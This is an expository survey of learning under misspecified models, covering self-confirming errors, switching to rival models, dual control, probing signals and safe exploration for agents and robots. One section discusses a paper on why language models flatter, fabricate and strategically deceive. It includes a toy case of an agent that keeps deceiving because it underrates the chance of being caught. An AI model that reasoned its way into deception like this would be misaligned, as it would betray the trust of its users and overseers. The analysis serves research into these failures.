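Under misspecification, Esponda and Pouzo point out, beliefs can stay wrong, and depend on the agent's own behaviour, however much it experiments. One of their examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, is an instructor who sees a student's performance $s$, praises or criticises him, and then sees a second performance $s'$. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the instructor's comments have no effect. But he doesn't know that extreme performances tend to be followed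 by more ordinary ones. He believes that

$$s'=s+\theta_x+\text{noise},$$

where $\theta_C$ is the effect of criticism and $\theta_P$ that of praise. He wants $s'$ to be high. He also pays a cost of $\kappa|s|$ whenever he criticises an above-average performance or praises a below-average one.

Suppose he starts out honest. The performances he criticises average −0.8 and the next ones average 0, so criticism appears to add 0.8. Praise appears to subtract 0.8 for the same reason. He therefore begins to criticise performances that are slightly above average. His cutoff $c$ settles where the cost of insincerity equals the apparent benefit of criticism:

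$$\kappa c=\theta_C-\theta_P=\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)\,(1-\Phi(c))},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. With $\kappa=2$, the cutoff is 0.88, and he criticises 81% of all performances.

The instructor has plenty of trials of both actions, but he chooses them in different circumstances and attributes the effect of the circumstances to the action. If he always tossed a coin instead, the students he praised and those he criticised would start from the same average, and he would correctly find no difference between praise and criticism. Tossing a coin for one performance in ten is not enough. His cutoff falls only to 0.72, and he still criticises 76% of the other performances.

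The same thing can happen when actions affect which situations come next. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker who doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new jobs are scarce. Much of her job hunting therefore happens in bad times, so she becomes too pessimistic about finding work and accepts wages that are too low.

They also show that experimentation can have negative value for the agent in these settings. In a problem that simply repeats, an agent never expects to be worse off for having more information. But when one observation changes both the agent's situation and its beliefs, it may put the agent in a good situation while lowering the value the agent expects from it. An agent that takes this into account can reject an action that would look optimal if its beliefs were fixed.

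### Why behaviour can cycle

Some agents never settle on an action. In Ba's simpler version of the worker's problem, the worker works alone and his output averages $(a+b)\,\omega$, where $a$ is his effort, $b$ is his ability, and $\omega$ is now the return to effort. The true values are $b=1$ and $\omega=2$, so the best effort is 2. Suppose the worker is underconfident and certain that $b=0.3$, but his estimate of $\omega$ can take any value.

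If he chooses effort 2, output averages 6. He fits this with $2.3\,\omega=6$, which gives a return of 2.61. Any return above 2.5 makes effort 3 look better than effort 2, so he switches to effort 3. Output then averages 8, which he fits with $3.3\,\omega=8$, for a return of 2.42. This is below 2.5, so he goes back to effort 2. Each effort level produces data that make the other look better. As his record grows, his estimate approaches 2.5, where the two look equally good, and he keeps alternating, choosing effort 2 on about 59% of days.

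With an estimate of 2.5, the agent expects outputs of 5.75 and 8.25, but the true averages are 6 and 8. These errors never go away, because reducing one error would increase the other.

However, an agent can cycle between actions even without a lasting misfit between its model and the results. Ba (2025), in the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”*, gives an agent two actions, 1 and 2, that both pay 0.25 on average. The agent's model predicts an average of $(\omega-a)^2$ for action $a$, with $\omega$ equal to 1, 1.5 or 2. If the agent thinks $\omega=1$ is more likely than $\omega=2$, it prefers action 2, whose results favour $\omega=2$ over $\omega=1$ by 0.25 nats per step. Once it thinks $\omega=2$ is more likely, it prefers action 1, whose results favour $\omega=1$ again. The agent's beliefs converge on $\omega=1.5$, which fits both actions exactly, but it keeps switching between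 them forever.

### An agent that can switch to a rival model

All these agents keep the same set of hypotheses for life. Ba studies an agent that has a rival model $R$ as well as its own model $M$. Each model contains several hypotheses with prior weights $w$. The agent calculates how much better the rival explains its whole record:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{\theta\in R}w_R(\theta)\,P_\theta(\text{record})}{\sum_{\theta\in M}w_M(\theta)\,P_\theta(\text{record})}.$$

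If $\lambda_t$ exceeds a threshold $\alpha > 1$, the agent adopts the rival model. It can switch back by the same rule. It chooses actions using only its current model, so it never acts just to find out which model is better.

Ba says a model persists if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually uses it forever. A wrong model can do this against every possible rival, including the exact truth. Three things are necessary:

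- The model must have a self-confirming equilibrium, so that it predicts the results of the agent's own actions perfectly in the long run.
- The agent must be able to settle there. If it used only this model, there must be a positive probability that it eventually took only the equilibrium's actions.
- The agent's prior must give the hypotheses behind such equilibria a combined weight of at least $1/\alpha$.

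The first two conditions are also sufficient for a wrong model to persist under some choice of prior. The agent's stubbornness affects only the third condition. A higher threshold for abandoning a model lets a wrong one persist from a less favourable prior, but no threshold lets a model persist if it keeps making errors the agent can see.

The weight condition comes from the formula for $\lambda_t$. Suppose the rival consists of the truth alone. Once the record has ruled out the agent's other hypotheses, the denominator reduces to the true probability of the record times the prior weight $w$ of the hypothesis that fits, so $\lambda_t$ approaches $1/w$. With a threshold of 20, a prior weight of 2% gives a ratio of 50, which makes a switch certain. A prior weight of 10% gives a ratio of only 10, which is below the threshold.

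Suppose the lone worker is now overconfident. He is sure that his ability is 3 when it is 1, and he considers returns of 1, 2 and 3. At effort 1, output averages $(1+1)\times2=4$. His model predicts exactly this average if the return is 1, since $(1+3)\times1=4$, and a return of 1 makes effort 1 optimal. He therefore predicts average output correctly while earning 3.5 a day instead of 4.

A colleague suggests that the worker's ability is 1 and the return is either 1 or 2, a model that contains the truth. Suppose the worker gave 90% of his prior weight to a return of 1, while the colleague's model splits its weight equally between its two values. In the long run at effort 1, $\lambda_t$ approaches $0.5/0.9=0.56$, so the evidence slightly favours the worker's wrong model. Even if the colleague had proposed only the exact truth, $\lambda_t$ would approach just 1.11. In that case, the chance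 that $\lambda_t$ ever exceeds 20 by luck while the worker stays at effort 1 is at most 1 in 18.

Trying other effort levels wouldn't reveal the error if he compared only his own three hypotheses, because a return of 1 fits best at every effort from 0 to 3. If he also compared his colleague's model, about a week at effort 2 would be enough to reveal it. His model predicts an output of 5 at that effort when the true output is 6, so each day adds half a nat of evidence against it. But he has no reason to spend that week, because effort 2 is a waste according to his current model.

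The underconfident worker has no such refuge. His alternating efforts leave an error of a quarter of a unit each day, which gives about 0.03 nats of evidence. A rival consisting of the truth alone reaches a ratio of 20 after about 96 days. Ba proves more generally that overconfidence can persist against any rival, while underconfidence fails to over a wide range of values. (Extreme pessimism about investments also outlasts extreme optimism, for the reason that case B outlasts case A.)

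Switching can also interfere with the learning that leads to an equilibrium. In a constructed case in Ba's appendix, an agent with one model can reach a self-confirming equilibrium only if its first trial fails. But that failure also makes the rival model 1.5 times as likely as the agent's own. With a switching threshold of 1.2, the agent switches before reaching the equilibrium, and its later data prevent it from ever doing so. The later version of the theory, Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, therefore adds conditions that rule out such cases.

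### How far the agent is willing to look

A rival model can expose a bad fit even if it is far from the truth. Ba proves that when a model keeps making visible errors, a rival whose predictions are each slightly closer to the truth is enough to stop the original model from persisting. So a model that can persist against every slightly different rival can also persist against the exact truth.

This holds only if the agent is willing to consider changes in every direction. Suppose, for example, that the worker with the teammate is now willing to doubt his own ability but insists that it is at least as high as his teammate's. The table compares his model with two slightly different versions of it. The last column gives the daily evidence against each model, so a lower figure means a better fit.

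| | Own ability | Teammate's ability | Predicted output (true: 9) | Predicted review (true: 1) | Nats per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His model | 2 | 2 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Lower both | 1.9 | 1.9 | 7.41 | 3.61 | 2.97 |
| Lower own, raise teammate's | 1.9 | 2.05 | 8.00 | 3.61 | 2.21 |

If the agent lowers his estimate of his own ability, he can explain the reviews better. But his assumption then forces him to lower his estimate of his teammate's ability too, which makes the output harder to explain and worsens the overall fit. Lowering the first estimate without lowering the second would help, but his assumption rules that out. Ba shows that his model can persist against every nearby model the assumption allows, even though it produces nearly 3 nats of evidence against itself each day. Without the assumption, only models with the correct value for his own ability would persist.

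This case is more worrying for an agent that tests itself, because the agent has access to the evidence but its method for proposing rival models never produces one that could account for it.

### How a correct model can lose

The same switching rule can lead an agent away from the truth. One cause is a bad prior within a correct model, as in Ba's example of a newspaper reader. Suppose the political situation is balanced, so half of the original stories favour each side, but a left-leaning paper turns 60% of the stories that favour the right into stories that favour the left. It then prints 80% left-leaning stories. The reader's model allows for this slant, but he starts out almost certain that the situation favours the left, which would make 80% of the original stories left-leaning. He therefore expects 92% of the printed stories to lean left.

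A cruder rival model allows only "left" and "right" as answers and predicts 80% if the answer is "left", which matches the stories the reader sees. If the rival starts with equal weight on each answer, it passes a threshold of 20 after about 50 stories. The correct model would fit equally well if the reader concluded that the situation is balanced. But if he initially gave that possibility a weight of one in 10,000, reaching that conclusion would take about 130 stories, so he switches to the rival first. Ba proves that the chance of the crude model permanently replacing the correct one approaches 100% as the reader's initial certainty about either extreme approaches 100%.

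Having many rival models is also a danger. In an example with two actions, Ba starts the agent with an exactly true model and shows that the agent must abandon it. The threshold is 3. Each action produces one of five equally likely outcomes, and outcome 1 carries a penalty of 5. One action has no penalty of its own, and the other has a penalty of 0.03. Since both lead to the same outcomes, the agent should always take the action without a penalty, and at first it does.

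There are five rivals, one for each outcome, and all of them are correct about the costly action. For the free action, the rival that favours outcome 1 assigns that outcome a probability of 96%. The other four each assign 76% to their own outcome and 21% to outcome 1, slightly more than its true probability of 20%.

Whatever happens on the first step, one rival model gave it a probability of at least 76%, while the true model gave it 20%. The ratio is at least 3.8, so the agent switches to the rival. Under its new model, outcome 1 is more likely after the free action than after the costly one. Even one extra percentage point adds 0.05 to the expected loss, so the agent pays 0.03 to avoid it. From then on it takes only the costly action. All six models make the same predictions about that action, so the ratios stop changing and the agent keeps paying for protection it doesn't need.

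Each rival had only a one in five chance of looking good, but whatever the outcome, one of them would. The agent can address this by raising the threshold as the number of rivals grows. If there are $K$ rivals, the chance that at least one ever beats the truth by a factor of $\alpha$ is at most $K/\alpha$. With five rivals and a threshold of 100, the chance is at most 5%. Ba shows that the original conditions for a model to survive hold again once $\alpha$ is greater than $K$.

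Extra rivals can also expose errors that no single one would. In another of Ba's examples, an agent can take action 1, which reveals a quantity $x_1$, or action 2, which reveals $x_2$. The models predict these averages:

| | $x_1$, seen with action 1 | $x_2$, seen with action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's model | 1 | 1 |
| Rival A | 1 | 0 |
| Rival B | 0 | 1 |

Each action also reveals a second quantity that is relevant to the payoff. An agent that settles on either action concludes that the one it chose is better. Both actions are therefore Berk-Nash equilibria under the agent's model, but neither is self-confirming, because the model predicts an average of 1 for a quantity that actually averages 0.

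If rival A is the only alternative, the agent can keep its model by settling on action 1, because it then never observes the quantity on which the two models differ. It can likewise keep its model against rival B alone by settling on action 2. When the agent compares its model with both rivals, one of them fits the data better than its own model whichever action it takes. Each step adds half a nat to the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the better-fitting rival, so the likelihood ratio reaches 20 after about six steps.

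The agent still doesn't necessarily end up with the truth. If it was taking action 1, it switches to rival B, which predicts everything action 1 reveals. It can then keep rival B, and be wrong about $x_2$, forever.

### Judging a model without a rival

An agent could avoid the problem of choosing rival models by comparing its predictions directly with what happened. Cho and Kasa study this kind of agent in *Learning and Model Validation* (2015). According to Ba, they find that the dominant model depends on how quickly beliefs converge to a self-confirming equilibrium. A direct test would quickly reject the model of the worker with the teammate, whatever he was willing to believe about himself, because the reviews average 1 instead of 4. It would not reject the overconfident lone worker's model, because his predictions are right.

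Such a test also raises false alarms. Ba's appendix considers an agent that compares its model with whichever of a rival's hypotheses fits best in hindsight. If the rival includes every possible pattern of outcomes, it can always match the observed frequencies exactly. With two outcomes and a true model, the likelihood ratio exceeds 20 about 1.4% of the time at any one late date, but if the test runs forever, the ratio will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Ba proves that under this rule even a correct model is not guaranteed a lasting chance of survival against every rival. Weighting the rival's hypotheses by a prior avoids this, because it penalizes the rival for the many patterns it could have matched.

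Instead of rejecting its model, an agent could become more cautious as the fit worsens. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) develops this idea, and *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) groups it with other approaches based on goodness of fit. Such a rule could lead to cycles, as in the case of the delivery robot that misjudges a ramp because its model ignores the weather. The robot's model loses about 0.1 nats per climb compared with a model that separates wet and dry days. Suppose the robot's longer route succeeds 60% of the time, exactly as predicted, and the robot trusts its model enough to use the ramp only while its average loss is below 0.02 nats per trip.

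The robot climbs the ramp until its average prediction error passes 0.02, then takes the longer route. Its predictions there are good, so the average falls and it goes back to the ramp. In the long run it uses the ramp on one trip in five. Its caution limits the damage, but it never learns that the weather matters, and it regains confidence in its model by avoiding the place where the model fails. This kind of rule also doesn't protect against a self-confirming error, because the model then fits the robot's observations perfectly.

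An agent can also distrust its model before any evidence turns up against it. Formenti, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich from August 2026, develops the theory for players who fear that none of their hypotheses is right. One standard way to express this fear, due to Hansen and Sargent, is to value an action by its worst case, with a penalty for straying from the model's prediction $q$:

$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}=-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[e^{-u/\lambda}\right].$$

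A smaller $\lambda$ means more caution. Suppose the robot knows that it can deliver 80% of parcels through the corridor and estimates 85% over the bridge, where the true rate is 95%. A simple reward maximiser would cross the bridge and discover that it is better than estimated. With $\lambda=0.5$, the bridge is worth only 0.66, so a robot that fully trusts its corridor estimate stays in the corridor and never learns the bridge's true rate. But if the robot distrusts its model everywhere, the corridor's value also falls, to 0.59, and the robot crosses the bridge.

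So more caution can either create a self-confirming error or remove one, depending on how widely the agent applies it. Formenti similarly finds that, in games, greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on the set of behaviours that can be self-confirming, although better feedback always shrinks it. The effect of aversion becomes consistent if players observe their own payoffs and their fears are consistent, in a specified sense, with what they observe. Formenti also finds that some randomised strategies in ordinary Nash equilibria (in which every player's strategy is the best response to the others') stop being self-confirming, because a player whose beliefs are exactly right may still avoid an action for fear that they are wrong.

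Models can also be tested by how much their users earn, which doesn't depend on how well the models fit the data. The overconfident worker predicts perfectly but earns 3.5 a day, while a colleague with the same ability and the correct model earns 4. In a paper by He and Libgober, models that earn more spread through a population. In games, this process doesn't always favour the correct model. The paper constructs a false model whose followers believe that the outcome depends only on their own strategy. Against opponents with a correct model, that belief leads them to choose the strategy that is best to commit to, and they can earn more than people with the correct model.

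### Does the theory apply to language models?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) uses this theory to explain why language models flatter users, invent facts and deceive, even after training meant to prevent it. The paper treats the language model as an agent that learns from feedback with a misspecified model of what produces approval. For example, the agent may be unable to tell a correct answer from one the user agrees with.

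Because behaviour may cycle, Xu and colleagues use a broader concept than equilibrium, taken from later work by Esponda and Pouzo. The analysis starts with all possible actions, keeps only those that are optimal under at least one belief the agent could learn by taking actions in the current set, and repeats until no more are removed. For the underconfident worker, the best-fitting return is at least 2.42 whatever mixture of efforts he chooses, so efforts 0 and 1 are removed and efforts 2 and 3 remain. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action the agent keeps returning to must be in the final set. Xu and colleagues conclude that an AI system is guaranteed to be safe only if every action in that set is aligned.

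The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs eventually concentrate on the hypotheses that best fit its own record, and that its actions become optimal given those beliefs. The result also depends on which hypotheses the researcher allows the agent to consider. Xu and colleagues suggest a practical sign of misspecification, an action whose results no hypothesis fits. This sign can be absent even when the model is misspecified. If the overconfident worker could consider any return, some value would perfectly fit the results of each effort level, but no single value would fit the results of all of them.

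They claim that strategic deception depends on the structure of the agent's beliefs and not on the real risks. A toy case shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit by deceiving and loses 50 if it is caught. Its hypotheses put the chance of being caught at 1% at most, but the true chance is 30%. The 1% hypothesis fits best and gives an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the gain of 1, so the agent keeps deceiving. It would do the same if the true chance were 60%, because the 1% hypothesis would still fit best.

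Xu and colleagues tested models from six families: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They ran one experiment on flattery, invented facts and simple deception, and another on strategic deception. They mapped the models' behaviour under different reward schemes and report that it was safe only in narrow regions of the map, surrounded by large regions of stable misbehaviour. They say this matches the theory's predictions and "definitively rules out standard equilibrium models".

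That conclusion is too strong for a map of this kind. The theory describes a loop in which an agent's actions produce the data that keep its beliefs wrong. A language model that only reacted to the rewards described in its prompt could also behave safely under some schemes and badly under others, with abrupt changes between them, without learning anything from its past actions. *Epistemic Traps* lists in-context learning among its keywords, meaning that a model adapts to what is in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. A loop can operate within one long prompt if the model sees the results of its earlier choices there. But such learning normally ends with the conversation, so it would be little evidence about beliefs that a model acquired in training.

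Researchers could test whether the loop or the prompt is responsible by comparing two copies of a model. One copy would choose its own actions and see their results. The other would get the same instructions and rewards, but would see a record of results from somebody else's more varied choices. The copies should come to behave differently if the loop is responsible, and alike if the prompt is. Researchers could also show a third copy what every rejected action would have led to, as Fazio and colleagues did with half of their bean players. This should correct a self-confirming error, but it may leave a misspecified model as wrong as before.

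## Taking actions in order to test the model

Ba's overconfident worker could have found his mistake by spending a week at a different level of effort, but he never did because he chose each day's effort only for what it would earn. Probing means taking an action partly or wholly for what it reveals about the model. It can expose errors the agent would otherwise never find, but each test may reduce the agent's reward, and where there are traps, a single test can leave it in a state it can't recover from.

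### Dual control

Feldbaum coined the term dual control in 1960, according to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A controller that doesn't fully know the process it controls must both steer that process towards a goal and disturb it enough to learn how it responds. One action can do both. When the delivery robot turns its wheels sharply, it changes its position and improves its estimate of how strongly the wheels respond.

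Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, separated these effects by splitting the approximate expected cost of a command $u$ into three parts:

$$J(u)=J_D(u)+J_C(u)+J_P(u).$$

$J_D$ is the cost if the controller's current estimates are right. $J_C$, the caution term, covers uncertainty that the command cannot remove but can make more or less harmful. For example, a large command multiplies any error in the estimated response. $J_P$, the probing term, is the cost of the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions, and a more revealing command lowers it. The one-step cautious controller, which can turn itself off, omits $J_P$.

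They tested the idea on a process that drifts away from its target of zero:

$$x'=0.7x+bu+3.5+\text{noise}.$$

The controller starts at $x=0$ and gives two commands. Its belief about $b$ has a variance of 0.5. The table shows the average costs over 10,000 simulated runs for two cases that differ only in the initial estimate of $b$.

| Estimate of $b$ | | Ignoring uncertainty | Bar-Shalom and Tse's method | Best possible |
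|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | First command | 5.30 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| | Average cost | 17.18 | 12.65 | 12.50 |
| 0 | First command | 0 | 2.40 | 1.67 |
| | Average cost | 24.10 | 18.70 | 17.60 |

In the first case, caution reduces the best first command by more than half. In the second, a push is as likely to move the process up as down, so a controller that ignores uncertainty does nothing on the first step. It therefore learns nothing about $b$ and does nothing on the second step either. The best first command adds about 1 to the cost of the first step, but the information it gives about $b$ reduces the cost of the second by about 7.5.

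Probing mattered much less in Bar-Shalom and Tse's other cases. A simpler method that was cautious but didn't plan to learn did slightly better than theirs in six of the seven. They think the short horizon was one reason, since only one later decision could benefit from the test.

The exact solution can rarely be computed because the controller must plan over its own future beliefs. For each command, it has to consider every possible result, the belief it would then hold, and the best next command given that belief. With ten possible commands and ten distinguishable results, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100, giving $10^{20}$ after ten steps. *A continuous time formulation of stochastic dual control* (2020) notes that the optimal dual controller has been called "impossible" to calculate for real-world processes. Wittenmark describes a common approximation, which adds a term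 to the controller's objective that reflects how good its parameter estimates will be. In *Actively Learning Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ramadan, Hayajnh and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to approximate the optimal controller. Their controller continues to balance caution and probing after training ends.

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts how engineers who couldn't solve the general problem asked when probing gains nothing. This happens if the agent's actions don't affect the accuracy of its later estimates. For example, if a robot knows exactly how its steering works and its position sensor is equally noisy everywhere, it can subtract the effect of any command. It therefore locates itself equally well however it steers. If the sensor works better near a beacon, the robot can locate itself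 more accurately by driving towards the beacon.

### Persistent excitation

The steering robot that always used a gain of 2 could not distinguish the true model ($a=1.2$, $b=0.4$) from a false one ($a=0.6$, $b=0.1$). A small added signal is enough to separate them. Let the robot flip a coin at every step and add $d=+1$ or $d=-1$ to its correction, so that $u=-2x+d$. Its next position is then

$$x'=(a-2b)\,x+b\,d .$$

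Both models still give 0.4 for the first coefficient, but they give different values for the second. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 cm, the coin flips provide 0.045 nats of evidence per step, and the likelihood ratio typically reaches 20 after about 67 steps. With the coin flips, the robot's typical distance from the centre line rises from about 1.09 cm to 1.18 cm. The designer can fit the two coefficients, both 0.4, and then calculate $b=0.4$ and $a=0.4+2\times0.4=1.2$. Pelckmans (2010) teaches this two-step method, in which engineers first identify the whole loop from the added signal and then use the known controller to recover the system.

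A signal a tenth as large would need 100 times as many steps to provide the same evidence, because the evidence grows with the square of the signal. The squared deviation it causes at each step also shrinks by a factor of 100, so the total disturbance is the same but spread over a longer time.

Engee's software tutorial *Closed-loop identification* shows the effect in simulation. With feedback alone, estimates from 8,000 samples were as bad as those from 80. Adding a random signal made all three fitting methods work well with 80 samples, but the results were poor again when the signal was a fiftieth as large and the feedback was stronger.

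The signal must also vary in enough ways. Engineers call a signal $d_t$ persistently exciting of order $n$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_tD_t^{\top}\big]\succ0,\qquad D_t=(d_{t-1},\dots,d_{t-n})^{\top}.$$

An input signal is persistently exciting of order $n$ if no fixed weighted sum of its last $n$ values is always zero. A constant signal has only order 1, because subtracting each value from the next always gives zero. A single sine wave has order 2, and a sequence of coin flips has every order. Systems with longer memory generally need inputs of a higher order.

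Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) prove in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that a bounded test signal of high enough order makes a broad class of linear systems identifiable under a fixed, known controller. They also design a signal that keeps the disturbance within limits the user sets. At each step, the signal takes either the smallest or the largest value allowed, because one of these gives the most information.

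In the simulations, the estimates improved very slowly, if at all, without a test signal. An ordinary random signal sped up learning but often disturbed the output by more than 25% of its target value. The designed signal disturbed the output much less and produced a similarly accurate model by the end, although tighter limits on the disturbance slowed learning. In a second system, a delay made identification possible without any test signal, but allowing even a 2% disturbance made it much faster.

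Goodwin, Aguero and colleagues (2008) describe what can happen without such a signal. Engineers who wanted to improve a control system fitted models to data collected under feedback, with little outside excitation and large disturbances. The controller they designed from these models performed very poorly.

### Choosing inputs that separate rival models

Active fault diagnosis uses actions to test for a short list of possible faults. The engineer writes one model for the healthy machine and one for each fault, then chooses an input for which the models predict different results. In passive diagnosis, the engineer only watches normal operation, which may fit several models equally well.

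For example, suppose that of the two steering models, the true one describes a healthy robot and the other describes a robot whose steering motor has lost three quarters of its strength and whose drift is damped by a stiff joint. The robot is 10 cm off centre, and random disturbances have a standard deviation of 2 cm.

| Steering command | Next position if healthy | Next position if faulty | Evidence (nats) |
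|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (normal) | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 |
| −10 | 8 cm | 5 cm | 1.1 |
| 0 | 12 cm | 6 cm | 4.5 |
| +10 | 16 cm | 7 cm | 10.1 |

Normal steering does not expose this fault, but one step with no steering is usually enough to tell whether the robot has it. The most informative command in the table steers a robot without the fault away from the centre, so if the wall is 15 cm away, the engineer has to use a less informative command.

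Wenk and Bar-Shalom built this kind of test into a controller in 1980, and Bar-Shalom summarises the work in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement* (1985). The controller assigns a probability to each model in a finite list. For every candidate command, it estimates how the next observation would shift those probabilities and how much that information would improve its later decisions. It treats a list of more than two models as a set of two-model problems.

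Wenk and Bar-Shalom compared the probing controller in simulation with two controllers that learned only passively, from whatever their normal commands revealed. One acted as if the most probable model were true. The other found the best command under each model and averaged these commands, weighted by the models' probabilities. The probing controller performed better by a statistically significant margin. Other researchers had applied the averaging method to flight control for the F-8 aircraft, and Wenk and Bar-Shalom attribute the performance problems of such methods to passive learning. Bar-Shalom also reports simulations of an interceptor that must tell a target from a decoy and steers partly to make their differences easier to observe.

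The test can only identify faults on the list. Suppose a wheel has come loose, and the robot ends up at 20 cm after a step with no steering. The comparison favours the healthy model, which predicted 12 cm, over the faulty one, which predicted 6 cm. But 20 cm is four standard deviations from even the closer prediction, so an ordinary prediction check would reject both.

### Seeking disagreement

A large neural network has far too many parameters for an engineer to design a test for each one. A common substitute is to look for situations where the networks of an ensemble disagree. For $N$ networks $\hat T_i$ with average prediction $\bar T$, the disagreement is

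$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat T_i(s,a)-\bar T(s,a)\big\|^2 .$$

An exploring agent treats this disagreement among the networks as a reward. It plans a route to a situation where their predictions differ, acts there, and refits them to the result. If the new data bring the predictions into agreement, the reward for returning disappears. An agent that looked for surprises instead could keep returning to a door that jams at random. The door gives no reward for disagreement if the networks all predict the same 10% chance of a jam.

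Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) uses disagreement to explore with world models learned from camera images. But exploring everything is inefficient if the agent has a particular task. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2023) points out that a simulated walker can discover many ways of falling over, which hardly help it walk.

COPlanner uses the disagreement with opposite signs in the two places where the agent acts. Its policy proposes a few actions, and for each one the planner imagines several steps ahead and calculates

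$$\text{score}=\sum_t \hat r_t+\alpha\sum_t u_t .$$

When the agent practises inside its model, $\alpha$ is negative, so practice stays where the networks agree. In the real environment $\alpha$ is positive, so the agent goes to places where the predicted reward is high and the networks disagree. In case B, where the robot underrates the bridge, suppose the networks predict 50% on average with a disagreement of 40 points. If $\alpha$ is −1 in the model and +1 outside it, the bridge scores 10% during practice and 90% in the real environment. The corridor scores 80%, so the robot crosses the real bridge and corrects its estimate. It doesn't train on imagined crossings until it has done so.

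Wang and colleagues added COPlanner to two existing methods and averaged each result over eight runs per task:

| Tasks | Existing method | Gain in performance | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight control tasks using joint and position readings | MBPO | 16.9% | 40% better |
| Four harder tasks of the same kind | MBPO | 32.8% | Nearly doubled |
| Eight control tasks using camera images | DreamerV3 | 9.6% | More than doubled |

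They also tested the two halves separately, and exploring uncertain places accounted for most of the gain. Cautious practice alone helped less, and in one camera task with rare rewards it led to a failed run. This fits case B, in which caution without exploration leaves the agent unaware of better options. However, the "real" environments here were simulators that restart after every episode, so a fall had very little consequence for the agent.

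Disagreement between the networks doesn't reveal a wrong assumption that they all share. After a thousand climbs in the ramp example, the hypotheses all put the success rate near 70% and differ by only about 1.4 points, because none of them takes account of the weather. For a goods lift that the robot has used only three times, the uncertainty is about 16 points if every success rate seemed equally likely at first. A robot that seeks disagreement will therefore test the lift. Even if it climbs the ramp, refitting the hypotheses gives 70% again.

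Networks can also share an error about a place that none of them has data on. If they were trained only on indoor floors, they may all rate the bridge at 90%. Engineers' test signals have a similar limitation, because Hu and colleagues' proof assumes that the true system has the same form as the model. One precaution is to test some actions on a fixed schedule, whatever the networks predict, and to check the results separately for different conditions, such as wet and dry days. This would expose both errors, but it means trying actions that the agent has no evidence are safe.

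### Why trying everything is dangerous

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent that explores very thoroughly will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated in a dangerous environment. The proof covers agents that are guaranteed, in every environment a computer could simulate, to eventually do as well as possible from the situation they are then in, even if it is a trap.

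The proof first shows that such an agent must keep trying everything, over and over. Suppose a robot keeps passing a stairwell door but opens it only three times. In some computable environment, the robot would see exactly the same things, but opening the door a fourth time would bring maximal reward forever. The robot never does, so it isn't optimal in that environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent therefore has to keep testing, unlike the agent with the dogmatic prior, which stuck to one policy because it expected hell if it deviated and never tested this.

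If an agent keeps trying an action that has even a small fixed chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving falls to zero. According to the theorem, any event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot destroy itself must have lost most of its ability to act.

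The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. It also gives no timescale, and a designer can avoid its conclusion by requiring something weaker than optimality in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward may stop exploring once the likely benefit is too small, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question.

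### Cheaper tests and what they assume

An agent can reduce the risk of testing by choosing tests that it can undo. The robot might roll one metre onto the bridge and come back before it tries to cross. Cohen and colleagues list methods that take only actions from which the agent can probably return, and compare this with parents who arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes do no permanent harm. But the agent usually has to predict whether it can return, and that prediction may come from the same model it wants to test.

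Testing in a simulator removes the danger altogether, but the robot can't use its own learned model as the simulator. A simulator helps only if somebody built it from separate knowledge, such as an engineer's measurements of the bridge, and even then it can reveal only the errors that it doesn't share with the robot's model.

The mentor can also run the tests. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It defers to the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects watching the mentor to change its beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. Under much the same assumptions as the pessimistic agent, it is also guaranteed to eventually match the mentor while deferring less and less.

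Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 squares, some of which held traps with a penalty of 30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves and kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own, a wrong generalisation can still lead it into a trap.

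Letting the mentor act protects the agent more than letting him veto its plans. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may fail to recognise the danger in a sequence of actions an agent proposes, yet never carry out that sequence himself, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. The drawback is that Mentee only tests actions the mentor would take anyway.

The remaining approach expands outward from situations already known to be safe. It assumes that safety changes smoothly, so a small step from a comfortable position can't lead to disaster. Suppose the robot measures how far the bridge is from its sagging limit under a load of $w$ kilograms, and calls this margin $m(w)$. It assumes that the margin changes by at most $L$ millimetres per kilogram:

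$$|m(w)-m(w')|\le L\,|w-w'| .$$

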